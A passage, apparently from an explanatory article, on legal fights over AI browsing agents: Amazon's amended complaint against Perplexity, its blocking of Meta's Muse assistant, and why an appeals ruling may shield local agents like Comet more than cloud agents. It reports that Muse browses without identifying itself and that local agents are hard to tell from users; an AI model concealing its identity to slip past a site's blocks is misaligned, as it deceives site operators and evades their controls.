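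Amazon has since turned to those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had accepted. Amazon also complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised it in some other way.

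The appeals court's reasoning depends on Comet running on the user's computer. A cloud agent connects to the site from computers that its maker or a supplier controls, so the ruling may not protect it. Local agents therefore have the clearest legal protection, and they are also the hardest to tell from their users.
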